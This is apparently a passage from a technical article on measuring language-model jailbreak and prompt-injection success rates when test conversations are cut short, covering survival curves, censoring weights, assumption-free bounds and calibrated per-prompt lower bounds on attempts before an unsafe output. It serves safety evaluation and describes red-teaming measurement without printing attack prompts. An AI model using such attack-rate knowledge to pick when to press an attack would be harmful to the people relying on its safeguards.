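| *Helpful to a Fault*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 and 10 strategies | 28.0 | 32.3 | 4.3 points | 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5, mean of five attacks | 10 and up to 50 interactions | 36.6% | 53.6% | 17.0 points | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 10 and 100 attempts | 33.6% | 63% | 29.4 points | 47% |
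| Claude Opus 5, prompt injection | 1 and 15 attempts | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.8 points | 90% |

The first two rows use the same requests, models, judge and budgets, but the share of failures missed is seven times as large for BoN as for ReNeLLM. No single correction factor would therefore fit both.

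## Correcting the rate with survival curves and censoring weights

When some conversations in a test run longer than others, the analyst can use the longer ones to estimate what would have happened in the shorter ones. In the 100-conversation example, the hazard was 10 per cent per turn, and a random 40 conversations stopped after turn 5. The true failure rate by turn 10 was 65.1 per cent, and neither counting the stopped conversations as safe nor dropping them gave that figure.

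### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard correction in 1958. It includes each conversation in the calculation only for as long as the evaluator observed it.

The analyst works through the turns in order. Let n(t) be the number of conversations still under observation at turn t, and d(t) the number that fail at that turn. Then d(t)/n(t) estimates the hazard, and 1 − d(t)/n(t) is the fraction of conversations that survive the turn. Multiplying these fractions gives the estimated survival curve (the hat marks an estimate):

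Ŝ(t) = (1 − d(1)/n(1)) × (1 − d(2)/n(2)) × … × (1 − d(t)/n(t)).

A conversation that stopped after turn 5 counts in n(1) to n(5) and in nothing later. These are the expected numbers for some of the turns in the example:

| Turn | Under observation | New failures | Fraction surviving the turn | Ŝ(t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.810 |
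| 5 | 65.6 | 6.6 | 0.90 | 0.590 |
| 6 | 35.4 | 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.531 |
| 7 | 31.9 | 3.2 | 0.90 | 0.478 |
| 10 | 23.2 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.349 |

After turn 5, 59.0 conversations have not failed. The evaluator stops 23.6 of them, so 35.4 enter turn 6. Failures fall in proportion to the number of conversations, so the estimated hazard stays at 10 per cent. The estimated failure rate by turn 10 is 1 − 0.349, or 65.1 per cent, which matches the true rate.

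The same curve also corrects the average time. Its restricted mean over ten turns is 6.5 turns, whereas the recorded times average 5.5.

### Why the end of the curve is least certain

Analysts usually calculate the uncertainty of a Kaplan–Meier curve with Greenwood's formula:

Var[Ŝ(t)] ≈ Ŝ(t)² × the sum, over turns k = 1 to t, of d(k) / [n(k) × (n(k) − d(k))].

In the example, this gives the ten-turn failure rate a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The standard error would be 4.8 points if all 100 conversations had run to turn 10, and 6.2 points if the analyst had used only the 60 long ones. The short conversations therefore make the estimate more precise, but they don't fully make up for the missing turns.

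Each term in the sum is roughly the hazard divided by the number of conversations under observation, so the same hazard adds more uncertainty when fewer conversations remain. In the example, turns 6 to 10 account for almost three-quarters of the sum, although the hazard is constant. If only two conversations remain and one fails, the estimated survival curve drops by half. A late drop is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations were still under observation.

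Greenwood's formula works badly when failures are rare. A turn without a failure adds nothing to the sum, so a test with no failures gets a standard error of zero. But an evaluator who runs 50 conversations for ten turns each and sees no failures can't rule out a ten-turn failure rate of 5.8 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. For a well-defended model tested with the same turn limit in every conversation, an exact binomial limit like this one is more informative than Greenwood's formula.

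### Counting later failures more heavily

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting also gives 65.1 per cent. It counts each observed failure at turn t as 1/G(t) failures, where G(t) = P(C ≥ t) is the probability that observation would have lasted to turn t if no failure had occurred. Failures that the evaluator was less likely to see therefore get more weight.

In the example, every conversation could run to turn 5, so G is 1 for the first five turns and the 41.0 failures in those turns count once each. Only 60 per cent could run further, so G is 0.6 from turn 6 to turn 10. Each of the 14.5 failures in those turns counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67, for a weighted count of 24.2. The total is 65.1 failures per 100 conversations.

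Prince and colleagues explain that the weights let the remaining cases account for the excluded ones. The 23.6 conversations that stopped after turn 5 get a weight of zero. The 20.9 that reached the end of turn 10 without a failure get a weight of 1.67 each, for a weighted total of 34.9. Adding the 65.1 weighted failures brings the total back to 100.

The proof that this works is short. The weighted estimate of F(H) is the sum of 1/G(T) over all observed failures up to turn H, divided by the number of conversations. Take a conversation that would fail at turn t, where t is no later than H. The evaluator sees the failure only if C ≥ t. If C is independent of T, the probability of this is G(t). The conversation therefore adds 1/G(t) with probability G(t), and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds

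G(t) × 1/G(t) = 1.

A conversation that would not fail by turn H always adds zero, so the expected value of the estimate is F(H), the probability of a failure by turn H.

The proof holds for any hazard shape, but it requires G to be known and the stopping time to be independent of the failure time. It also requires positivity, meaning that G(t) is above zero at every turn up to H on which a failure could occur. Without positivity, some failures have no chance of being observed, so weighting cannot account for them.

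Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. Suppose the evaluator let only one conversation in a hundred run past turn 5. Each later failure would count 100 times, so in a test of 100 conversations, a single late failure would add 100 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The estimate would be right on average over many such tests but far off in most of them. Weights also magnify the judge's mistakes, since a false alarm at turn 8 gets the same weight as a real failure at that turn.

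Analysts often estimate G from the log, even when they know the intended probabilities. If 59 conversations get through turn 5 and 35 continue, each later failure counts 59/35 times. Estimating G this way for the whole test makes the weighted estimate identical to the Kaplan–Meier one, and it can't exceed 100 per cent. *Expert Kaplan–Meier estimation* (2022) uses this weighted form to prove that the estimator converges on the true curve when censoring is entirely random. The two methods differ when some conversations were more likely to be stopped than others, because weights can account for those differences, unlike a single Kaplan–Meier curve.

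### Tests in which every conversation has the same budget

Survival analysis does not correct the ten-turn failure rate if every conversation had a ten-turn budget, because there is nothing to correct. Conversations can leave such a test before turn 10 only by failing, so the number entering each turn is the number that survived the one before. The Kaplan–Meier product then becomes

n(2)/n(1) × n(3)/n(2) × … × n(11)/n(10),

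where n(11) is the number that got through turn 10. Everything cancels except n(11)/n(1), the share of conversations that never failed. One minus that share is the ordinary attack success rate (ASR).

Both methods give 26.7 per cent on Owiredu-Ashley's data, and they also agree on the discovery curves in *Helpful to a Fault*. A curve from such a test still shows when the failures occurred. But it ends at the budget, and a reader who sees "Kaplan–Meier" could easily assume that the researchers had adjusted for failures after that point.

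Neither survival curves nor censoring weights can estimate the failure rate beyond turn 10 if every conversation stops there. G, the probability that a conversation has not been censored, is 1 up to turn 10, so every observed failure counts once. It is zero from turn 11, which violates positivity, the requirement that G be above zero throughout the period being estimated. An evaluator can estimate the failure rate at turn 30 without running every conversation that far by stopping a random 90 per cent at turn 10, running the rest to turn 30, and counting each later failure ten times. For a model with a hazard of 5 per cent per turn, about 60 of 100 conversations would get through turn 10 without a failure, and about six of those would continue. Six conversations would give only a rough estimate.

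### When stopping depends on the conversation

The methods recovered the true rate in the example because the evaluator picked the 40 short conversations at random, so the stopped conversations had the same hazard from turn 6 onwards as the ones that continued. When the hazards differ, stopping is informative and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is biased.

Take a new set of 100 conversations, half with a hazard of 20 per cent at every turn and half with a hazard of 2 per cent. The true failure rate by turn 10 is 53.8 per cent. After turn 5, 16.4 of the high-risk conversations and 45.2 of the low-risk ones are still running. The table shows what happens if the evaluator stops some of these and runs the rest to turn 10:

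| Conversations stopped after turn 5 | Stopped counted as safe | Kaplan–Meier | True rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random half | 46.1% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Four in five of the low-risk ones | 50.3% | 67.2% | 53.8% |
| Four in five of the high-risk ones | 45.0% | 46.7% | 53.8% |

The middle row shows what an evaluator might get by stopping conversations that seem unlikely to produce an unsafe output. High-risk conversations make up 27 per cent of those that got through turn 5 but 64 per cent of those that continue. The Kaplan–Meier estimator applies the hazard of this riskier group to all the conversations, so its estimate is 13.4 points too high. Counting the stopped conversations as safe gives an estimate only 3.5 points too low, so the correction makes the estimate worse here.

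In the last row, censoring cuts off the conversations closest to failure, as would happen if a provider suspended accounts when an attack started to work. The corrected rate is 7.1 points too low, barely better than the uncorrected rate.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Informative Censoring*, documented a large error of the first type in hospital data. They studied 441 COVID-19 patients in New York who received plasma from recovered patients. The standard analysis censors patients who leave hospital alive on the day they leave, as many did. But patients who go home early tend to be younger and healthier, so those who remain are at higher risk. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 30-day mortality was 43.1 per cent, while death records showed that the true figure was 24.0 per cent.

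Counting every patient who went home as alive gave an estimated mortality of 24.6 per cent. Weights based on each patient's characteristics and treatment gave a similar estimate of 22.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 14.6 to 30.2), because almost all the patients who went home did survive. Similarly, an evaluator who abandons conversations only when the model is very unlikely to fail could get a less accurate failure rate from a standard survival curve than from the ordinary ASR.

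Censoring by a budget fixed in advance can also be informative if the budget is related to risk, as the script lengths in *SaFeR-Steer* may have been. The same problem arises if an evaluator works through requests from easiest to hardest and runs out of money during the hard ones.

Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, give some reason to think that many violations of independent censoring cause little bias. They calculated the Kaplan–Meier curve for a range of populations made up of groups with different risks of death and censoring. The curve was noticeably wrong only when censoring was heavy and the two risks were strongly related. In one such case, five equal groups had death rates of 1 to 5, and censoring removed about two-thirds of the people. When true survival was 20 per cent, the curve gave 31.2 per cent if the groups most likely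 to die were also the most likely to be censored, and 8.7 per cent if they were the least likely.

That reassurance applies to weak or accidental links, not to the strong link that a three-refusal rule creates on purpose.

An analyst can't tell from the recorded times and failure flags alone whether failure and stopping are independent. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that some model in which they are independent fits any such record perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence of independence. In Tsiatis's example, two causes of death are linked, and the aim is to estimate how long people would live if only one of them existed. For one choice of values, 61 per cent would survive to age 5 (in arbitrary units), but an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 17 per cent, even with unlimited data.

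### Using the conversation to calculate the weights

Evaluators usually have the transcripts as well as the times and flags. If a rule stops conversations based on the model's replies, the transcript contains everything the rule used, whereas a hospital's records seldom contain everything that led a doctor to send a patient home.

The log should also give the reason for each stop, because stops caused by refusals need special treatment, while those caused by a network fault or a uniform budget don't. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* offers a sensible starting point for logs without reasons. It recommends finding out what predicts that a patient will be lost to follow-up, and whether the same factors predict the event under study. If they do, it suggests weighting. For an evaluator, the obvious factors to check are the number of refusals so far, the judge's latest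 score and the type of request.

The weights then depend on the conversation. Let p(k) be the probability that the evaluator stops after turn k, given everything in the conversation up to that turn. A failure at turn t gets the weight

1 / [(1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(t − 1))].

*Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes how to estimate the probability that a patient in a clinical trial is still under observation. The analyst fits a logistic regression that predicts stopping at each visit from the patient's initial characteristics and later measurements, then multiplies together the probabilities of not stopping. *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) describes a common way to use the inverses of these probabilities as weights. The analyst recalculates the weights at each event time, applies them to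 both the failures and the cases still under observation, and otherwise computes the Kaplan–Meier curve as usual.

This replaces the original independence assumption with a weaker one. *Prediction meets causal inference* explains that when patients start a treatment partway through a study, the decision to start must be unrelated to future risk after accounting for the recorded history. The same assumption is plausible for an automated stopping rule with a complete log. It is less plausible if a human tester stops on a hunch or a provider blocks an account for undisclosed reasons.

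Censoring weights may not correct the bias if they omit an important part of the history. When Lin and colleagues left out whether a patient was on a ventilator, the estimated effect of age on mortality fell back close to the unweighted result. In simulations of bowel growths returning after removal, *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* found that weighting the survival curve by patients' risk scores reduced the bias, while the plain proportion of recurrences tended to be too low.

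Censoring weights cannot correct for a rule that always stops a conversation after three refusals, whichever variables we include. The probability of continuing is then 0, and computing the weight would require dividing by it. The log contains no conversations that continued past that point, so we cannot use it to estimate how they would have ended.

### Stopping at random with known probabilities

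The evaluator can avoid this by continuing a random fraction of the conversations that the rule would have stopped. In the two-group example, suppose the evaluator continues a random one in five of the low-risk conversations after turn 5 and all of the high-risk ones. Per 100 conversations, the test then has 38.4 failures in the first five turns, 11.0 later failures in the high-risk group and 0.87 in the low-risk group. Counting each later low-risk failure five times raises the 0.87 to 4.3, and the total gives the true rate of 53.8 per cent. Kaplan–Meier gives 67.2 per cent on the same conversations because it ignores the difference in stopping probabilities.

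The evaluator still saves most of the compute that the unpromising conversations would have used, but the estimate is noisier. Only about nine low-risk conversations continue, usually with zero or one failure among them, and each failure moves the estimated rate by five points.

Random stopping also removes the need to estimate the probabilities. Lotan and colleagues, who study how many steps AI agents need to finish a task, design their stopping rule this way. For each task, they set a probability of running the agent up to a chosen number of steps and never let that probability fall below a fixed minimum. A fresh random draw then decides whether to run it. Independence and positivity therefore hold by construction, and the weights are exact. (They use the weights to adjust predictions of completion time, not to estimate a failure rate.)

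They also reduce the noise by adding a prediction to each weighted result. For a failure rate, suppose a statistical model gives a conversation a probability r of failing before the horizon, and the evaluator continues the conversation with probability π. If the evaluator stops it, it contributes r. If the evaluator continues it, it contributes 1/π if it fails and zero if it doesn't, minus r × (1/π − 1) in either case. The terms containing r average out to zero over the random draw, so a bad prediction doesn't bias the estimate. A good prediction makes the estimate less variable, because stopped conversations no longer contribute zero.

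The evaluator can legitimately choose the probability here after seeing the first few turns, as long as they log it and make a random draw. However, Davidov and colleagues' guarantees do not cover this design.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the stopped conversations

If the evaluator has already finished a test with a non-random stopping rule, these corrections may no longer be possible. If so, the remaining option is to report a range for the failure rate by the horizon. The lower end assumes that none of the stopped conversations would have failed by then, and the upper end assumes that all of them would have. In the 100-conversation example, the range was 55.5 to 79.1 per cent. Peterson (1976) showed in *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions* that bounds of this kind are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without an extra assumption.

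This range contains every failure rate that the data allow, including the Kaplan–Meier estimate, and is often too wide to be useful. Slud and Rubinstein proposed narrowing it by assuming a limit on how much the stopped cases differ from those that continued. If the hazard of a stopped conversation is between half and twice that of one that continued, the range in the example shrinks to between 60.8 and 71.3 per cent.

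They tried this on 167 men with prostate cancer who had died of heart attacks, strokes or blood clots in the lung, treating deaths from strokes and clots as censoring. The estimated chance of avoiding a fatal heart attack for 51 months was 31 per cent. The assumption-free bounds were 17 and 43 per cent. Assuming that the hazards differed by at most a factor of two narrowed the bounds to 26 and 36 per cent.

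The factor of two has to come from outside the data. An evaluator could choose it by resuming a random sample of the stopped conversations, if the saved transcripts and the same version of the model are available. Without such a sample, the evaluator should use wider limits, because a three-refusal rule could easily produce a difference much larger than a factor of two.

When all conversations share one budget, the assumption-free range is a single number at the budget and very wide beyond it. In Owiredu-Ashley's fifteen conversations, the observed failure rate by turn 10 is 26.7 per cent. Any number of the eleven remaining conversations might fail at turn 11, so the range for that turn and every later one is 26.7 to 100 per cent.

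## Guaranteed lower bounds and the choice of which conversations to continue

Unlike a doctor running a survival study, an evaluator of language models decides when observation ends. If the evaluator stops conversations at random with recorded probabilities, the censoring weights are exact. The evaluator can also choose those probabilities to get the most information from a fixed budget.

Davidov and colleagues built a method on this advantage. For each prompt, it gives a number of attempts that the prompt will probably reach before the first unsafe output, rather than one failure rate for the whole test. The method has a guaranteed limit on how often those numbers are too high.

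### What a lower predictive bound means

Davidov and colleagues call the failure time of a repeated prompt its time-to-unsafe-sampling, meaning the number of responses the model has to generate to produce an unsafe one. This number can be finite even for an innocent prompt, and they give the example of a request for a joke that would make the user's grandfather laugh. The first few jokes may be harmless, but if the user keeps asking, one of them may demean a minority.

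A lower predictive bound L(X) for a prompt X is a number of attempts that satisfies

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the share of prompts that the evaluator is willing to get wrong. With α at 10 per cent, at least 90 per cent of new prompts should reach their bound. Statisticians call this percentage the coverage. (A prompt that reaches its bound has produced at least L − 1 safe responses. Davidov and colleagues' informal description says L, which is one too many.)

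The bound is much lower than the mean failure time. If each independent attempt at a prompt has a 1 per cent chance of producing an unsafe output, the mean failure time is 100 attempts, but the 90 per cent lower bound is 11, because the chance of a failure in the first ten attempts is 9.6 per cent. If the chance is one in a million, the bound is about 105,000 attempts.

A lower bound of 1 is always valid, because no failure can come before the first attempt, but it is useless. An evaluator therefore wants the highest bounds that still achieve the stated coverage.

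Lower bounds also limit the ordinary failure rate. If a prompt fails by attempt H although its bound is above H, the bound was wrong, and at most a share α of bounds are wrong. Every other failure by attempt H comes from a prompt whose bound is H or less. It follows that

F(H) ≤ α + P(L(X) ≤ H).

Suppose 70 per cent of prompts have bounds above 100 attempts. At 90 per cent coverage, the failure rate within 100 attempts is then at most 10 + 30, or 40 per cent. The stopped-as-safe rate is a lower limit, so the two together give a range for the failure rate. But the upper limit can never be less than α (10 per cent here), so it is of little use for a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand.

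### Calibrating the bound

If the evaluator knew the distribution of T for every prompt, the bound would simply be its 10 per cent quantile, the point before which at most 10 per cent of first failures occur. In practice a statistical model has to predict the quantile from the text of the prompt, and the prediction may be badly wrong. Davidov and colleagues correct it in five steps:

1. Divide the available prompts into a training set and a calibration set.
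2. Generate responses to the training prompts and fit a model that predicts, for any prompt x and any level τ, the quantile q_τ(x).
3. Draw a random censoring time C for each calibration prompt before generating anything, then sample responses until a failure or attempt C.
4. For each level τ, estimate the miscoverage, which is the share of prompts that fail before their predicted quantile.
5. Choose the highest level at which the estimate is no more than α, provided that it is also no more than α at every lower level. The bound for a new prompt is the model's prediction at that level.

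The estimate in step 4 uses censoring weights. With n calibration prompts, it is

α̂(τ) = (1/n) × the sum of 1/P(C ≥ q_τ(X)) over all prompts with T < q_τ(X) ≤ C.

The condition q_τ(X) ≤ C selects the prompts whose budget was long enough to check the prediction. Each failure among them also represents failures the evaluator could not have seen, and the estimate is correct on average for the same reason the weighted failure rate is.

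Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts. The evaluator gives each one a 25 per cent chance of running to its predicted 20 per cent quantile and otherwise does not run it. About 250 prompts run, and 40 of those fail before their predicted 10 per cent quantile. Each failure counts four times, so the estimated miscoverage is 160 in 1,000, or 16 per cent. This is above 10 per cent, so the model's predictions are too optimistic. At the 6 per cent level, 24 of the 250 fail too early, so the estimate is 9.6 per cent. If 6 per cent is the highest level to pass, the evaluator uses the predicted 6 per cent quantile as the 90 per cent bound for every new prompt.

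An evaluator who counted the 750 unrun prompts as safe would have calculated a miscoverage of 4 per cent and concluded that the original bounds were too cautious. At this sampling rate, the evaluator would see only a quarter of the early failures and so would approve bounds that as many as 40 per cent of prompts fail to reach.

Davidov and colleagues adapted this procedure from a survival method by Gui and colleagues, who did not control the censoring and so needed either good estimates of the weights or good predictions of the quantiles. Davidov and colleagues need neither because they control the censoring and therefore know the weights. A poor prediction model makes the bounds low or nearly the same for every prompt, but they remain valid. After calibration, computing the bound for a new prompt takes a single query to the prediction model and no further responses from the language model.

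### How large weights weaken the guarantee

The calibration prompts are a random sample and could be unrepresentative. The guarantee therefore has two levels of probability. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the coverage on new prompts is at least

1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / n],

where γ is the largest possible weight and log is the natural logarithm. The result holds for any language model, any sampling budget and any distribution of prompts, as long as the calibration prompts and the new ones come independently from the same distribution.

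The term after 1 − α is a penalty for the randomness of the calibration. It shrinks as the number of prompts grows, but it is almost proportional to the largest weight. With 20,000 calibration prompts, a target of 90 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, the guarantee looks like this:

| Largest weight | Guaranteed coverage |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.8% |
| 5 | 80.9% |
| 10 | 72.5% |
| 20 | 55.3% |
| 50 | 3.4% |

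A weight of 50 means the evaluator had a 2 per cent chance of checking some prompt's bound. The guarantee is then almost uninformative, even with 20,000 prompts.

The method typically performs much better than these figures, because the guarantee has to allow for the worst case. If every weight is 10 and the true miscoverage is 10 per cent, the standard error of the estimate from 20,000 prompts is only about 0.7 percentage points, while the guarantee allows for an error of 17.5. Coverage for this design is therefore probably close to the 90 per cent target, but the theorem guarantees only 72.5 per cent, so an evaluator who quotes "90 per cent guaranteed coverage" is overstating the guarantee.

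The simplest way to assign censoring times produces very large weights. In what Davidov and colleagues call the Naive method, every prompt's budget is drawn at random from the same geometric distribution. If the average budget is ten responses, a prompt whose predicted quantile is 50 has only a 0.6 per cent chance of getting a budget that long, so its weight is about 175. Most of the responses go to runs that are too short to check the predicted quantile.

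### Dividing a budget between prompts

Davidov and colleagues' preferred design runs each prompt for up to f attempts with probability π, and otherwise does not run it at all. Here f is the prompt's predicted quantile at some moderately high level, such as 20 per cent when the target coverage is 90 per cent. The limit is set at f because a shorter run could not check a bound of f and a longer one would waste responses.

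The evaluator also caps f at a maximum, M. This limits the weights, since no weight can then exceed the larger of 1 and M divided by the average budget per prompt. With a maximum of 1,000 and an average budget of 100 responses, the largest possible weight is 10. However, the cap also means that no bound can exceed 1,000, even for a prompt that would last for 100,000 attempts.

That leaves the choice of π for each prompt. Assume that every prompt has the same probability m of failing before the bound under test. A prompt then contributes 1/π to the sum with probability mπ and otherwise contributes zero. Its contribution has a mean of m and a mean square of m/π. Averaging over n prompts gives the estimated miscoverage a variance of

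(m × w̄ − m²) / n,

where w̄ is the mean of 1/π over all the prompts. Since m and n are fixed, the evaluator gets the most precise estimate by making the mean weight as small as possible. The standard error therefore grows roughly with the square root of the mean weight, while the penalty in the guarantee grows with the largest weight.

The expected number of responses is at most the sum of f × π, which has to stay within the total budget B. To minimise the sum of 1/π under this constraint, we can use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which represents the value of one extra response. Setting the derivative for each prompt to zero gives

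−1/π² + λf = 0, so π = 1/√(λf).

The best probability is thus inversely proportional to the square root of the prompt's cost. The evaluator sets λ so that the total cost equals the budget. If the formula gives a probability above 1 for a prompt, the evaluator always runs that prompt and divides the remaining budget among the others.

Suppose two prompts need 25 and 400 responses, and the total budget is 100. The square roots of the costs are 5 and 20. Probabilities inversely proportional to these, 4/5 and 4/20, give an expected cost of 20 + 80, exactly the budget. The table compares this choice with two simpler rules.

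| Rule | Chance of running the 25-response prompt | Chance of running the 400-response prompt | Expected responses | Mean weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same chance for both | 23.5% | 23.5% | 100 | 4.25 |
| Half the budget for each | 100% | 12.5% | 75 | 4.50 |
| Smallest mean weight | 80% | 20% | 100 | 3.125 |

The long prompt requires sixteen times as many responses as the short one and has a quarter of the chance of being continued. Giving each prompt half the budget leaves 25 responses unused, because the short prompt can't use its full share. Davidov and colleagues also tested this equal split, which they call Basic, and a version that adds the maximum M, which they call Trimmed. They call the rule with the smallest mean weight Optimized.

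The square-root rule is best only if all prompts are equally likely to fail before their bounds. Otherwise, the best probability is proportional to √(m/f), so a prompt whose predicted bound is especially doubtful should get a higher probability. The evaluator doesn't know m for each prompt in advance, but a wrong guess only makes the estimate less precise. The estimate is still correct on average for any positive probabilities chosen before sampling begins.

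### Tests on simulated and real prompts

Davidov and colleagues first simulated 100,000 prompts, of which 90 per cent had a high chance of an unsafe output and 10 per cent a low one. Because they had set each prompt's chance themselves, they could calculate the true coverage. They repeated the random sampling 20 times with a target of 90 per cent. The results were:

- The uncalibrated prediction model fell short of the target.
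- The Naive method fell far short at small budgets and overshot at large ones.
- The Basic rule stayed around 90 per cent at medium and large budgets but varied a lot between repetitions.
- Trimmed stayed close to 90 per cent at every budget.
- Optimized also stayed close to 90 per cent, and varied the least.

The formula printed for average coverage in this test has its inequality reversed. It averages the probability that T is at most the bound, but the paper defines coverage as the probability that T is at least the bound. Anyone who reproduced the test from the printed formula would mainly be measuring how often the bounds fail. The reported values near 90 per cent fit the definition, so this is probably a misprint rather than a calculation error.

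For the test on real text, the researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences, each cut in half. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, completed each sentence from its first half. The Detoxify classifier scored each completion for toxicity, and a score above 0.5 counted as unsafe. The researchers used half of the prompts for training, 10 per cent for validation, 20 per cent for calibration and 20 per cent for the final test. They generated about 30 million completions in all.

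| Method | Result against the 90 per cent target |
| --- | --- |
| Uncalibrated | Coverage too high, so the bounds were needlessly short |
| Naive | Coverage too low and erratic at small budgets |
| Optimized | Close to 90 per cent at every budget, with little variation |

The uncalibrated model erred in opposite directions in the two tests. A fixed safety margin could not have replaced calibration, because nobody could have known in advance whether to lengthen or shorten the bounds. The Optimized bounds became longer as the budget grew, and were longer than the uncalibrated ones.

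Censoring limited what Davidov and colleagues could measure even in the final test, because they generated at most 2,400 completions per prompt. The Optimized bounds were always below that limit, so they could check every one directly. The other two methods sometimes gave higher bounds. If a prompt produced no unsafe output in 2,400 completions, the researchers couldn't tell whether it would have reached a bound of, say, 5,000. They therefore reported a range for the coverage of those two methods, counting all such prompts as misses for the low end and as successes for the high end.

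The low variation between runs reflects only the random budgets and completions, because all five runs used the same division of the data. It doesn't show how much the coverage would change with a different set of calibration prompts, which the guarantee also has to allow for.

The limited budget also applied only to calibration. The researchers generated 500 completions for each training prompt, about 25 million of the 30 million, and did not count these towards that budget. An evaluator with an expensive model might not be able to afford the training data, however the calibration budget is divided. Even a run of 500 safe completions rules out only failure chances above about 0.6 per cent per attempt, at 95 per cent confidence. For prompts with much rarer failures, the prediction model has to infer the quantile largely from other prompts.

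This experiment tested repeated sampling, in which the model completed the same half-sentence many times with no attacker. The theory also applies to multi-turn attacks, with T as the turn at which the attack succeeds, because it allows any dependence between successive responses to the same prompt. But the experiment can't show whether the prediction model could find useful differences between opening messages when the outcome depends on ten turns of adaptive attack.

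### Reacting to the conversation as it unfolds

The guarantee requires C and T to be independent given the prompt, so it no longer applies if an evaluator extends a run after a borderline reply or cuts one short after repeated refusals.

This restriction is serious for conversations because the first few replies can be more informative than the opening message. To see what goes wrong without it, suppose one prompt leads to two kinds of conversation. In half of them the first reply is evasive, and 40 per cent of these fail before the bound under test. In the other half the model refuses outright, and 4 per cent of these fail before the bound. The true miscoverage is therefore 22 per cent. The evaluator continues every evasive conversation and a random quarter of the others, so the overall chance of continuing is 62.5 per cent.

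If the evaluator uses that overall chance for the weights, each observed failure counts 1.6 times. Per 100 conversations, the evaluator will observe on average 20 failures among the evasive ones and 0.5 among the rest, so the estimate is 20.5 × 1.6, or 32.8 per cent. This is too high because the conversations most likely to fail were also the most likely to be continued. The correct weights are 1 for the evasive conversations and 4 for the rest, which give 20 × 1 + 0.5 × 4, or 22 per cent.

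So the evaluator can safely use the conversation so far to decide whether to continue it, if the weights reflect how that decision was made. The evaluator can make a new random draw after every turn, as long as the weights combine the logged probabilities of all the draws, as in the transcript-based correction for failure rates. *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) proposes DAPRO, a method for dynamic budget allocation in multi-turn evaluation.

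Turn-by-turn draws also suit an evaluator who wants to estimate the failure rate itself. In the earlier population, half the conversations have a hazard of 20 per cent per turn and half have 2 per cent, so the true ten-turn failure rate is 53.8 per cent. After five turns, finishing every surviving conversation would take another 272 turns per 100 conversations started, and the evaluator can run only 100. If the evaluator can tell from the transcript which group a conversation belongs to, the best chance of continuing it is proportional to the square root of its hazard, by the same reasoning as for prompts.

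| Chance of continuing after turn 5 | Extra turns | Stopped counted as safe | Weighted estimate | Standard error of weighted estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37% for all | 100 | 44.1% | 53.8% | 7.2 points |
| 81% for high-risk, 26% for low-risk | 100 | 48.4% | 53.8% | 6.3 points |
| 100% for all | 272 | 53.8% | 53.8% | 5.0 points |

(The standard errors are for a test of 100 conversations.)

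Using the transcript to set each conversation's chance of being continued makes the weighted estimate more precise without requiring more conversations. With equal chances, the evaluator would need about 28 per cent more conversations to get the same precision. Using the transcript also reduces the error in the stopped-as-safe rate, because the evaluator stops fewer of the conversations that are about to fail.

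With 100 conversations, the correction reduces the typical error only slightly. In the middle row, the stopped-as-safe rate is 5.3 points too low on average and has a standard error of 5.0 points, which gives a typical total error of 7.3 points. The weighted estimate has no bias, so its typical error is its standard error, 6.3 points. With 1,000 conversations, the typical error is 5.6 points for the stopped-as-safe rate and 2.0 points for the weighted estimate.

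Frequent draws create another problem because the continuation probabilities multiply. An evaluator who continues with probability 0.9 after each of nine turns has a 39 per cent chance of reaching turn ten, so a failure there counts 2.6 times. At probability 0.5, it counts 512 times, and one such failure among 1,000 conversations would add 51 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. A turn-by-turn rule therefore has to set a lower bound on the product of the probabilities over the whole conversation, not just on the probability at each turn.

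### Updating the bounds as tasks arrive

Davidov and colleagues' method fixes the calibration set before anyone uses the bounds. Lotan and colleagues' method, PROBE, drops that requirement and handles tasks that arrive one after another. Before each task, PROBE gives an upper bound on the number of interactions an AI agent will need to succeed. A random stopping rule then determines whether to check the bound.

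PROBE builds on an earlier rule that raises future bounds after a miss, when the agent needs longer than the bound, and lowers them when the agent finishes in time. This rule does not work under censoring, because when a task stops early, it may be unclear whether the bound was right. Counting every such task as a miss makes the bounds far too long, and ignoring the hidden misses makes them too short. PROBE avoids both errors by applying censoring weights to the misses, and it adds a prediction to reduce noise.

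Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software repairs, searches for medical documents and tasks with detailed formatting instructions, with a target of 90 per cent coverage. In the first two, PROBE came close to the target. The uncalibrated predictions covered too few tasks, while a simpler weighted version of the rule covered too many and gave much longer bounds. For the instruction tasks, their main result is that resource use stayed close to the budget.

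Its formal guarantee is weaker than these results, as with Davidov and colleagues' bound. One term in the guarantee allows for noise in the weights. If the smallest chance of checking a task is 10 per cent, that term alone lowers the guaranteed coverage by about 25 percentage points after 1,000 tasks, at 95 per cent confidence.

Lotan and colleagues suggest that the framework could also predict how many interactions it takes for an agent to behave unsafely or violate a policy, but they did not test this. A safety evaluator would normally want a lower bound on that number, which also takes fewer attempts to check than an upper bound. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent per attempt, checking the 90 per cent lower bound takes at most 11 attempts, while checking the 90 per cent upper bound can take 230. If some conversations would never fail, a valid upper bound for them may not exist.

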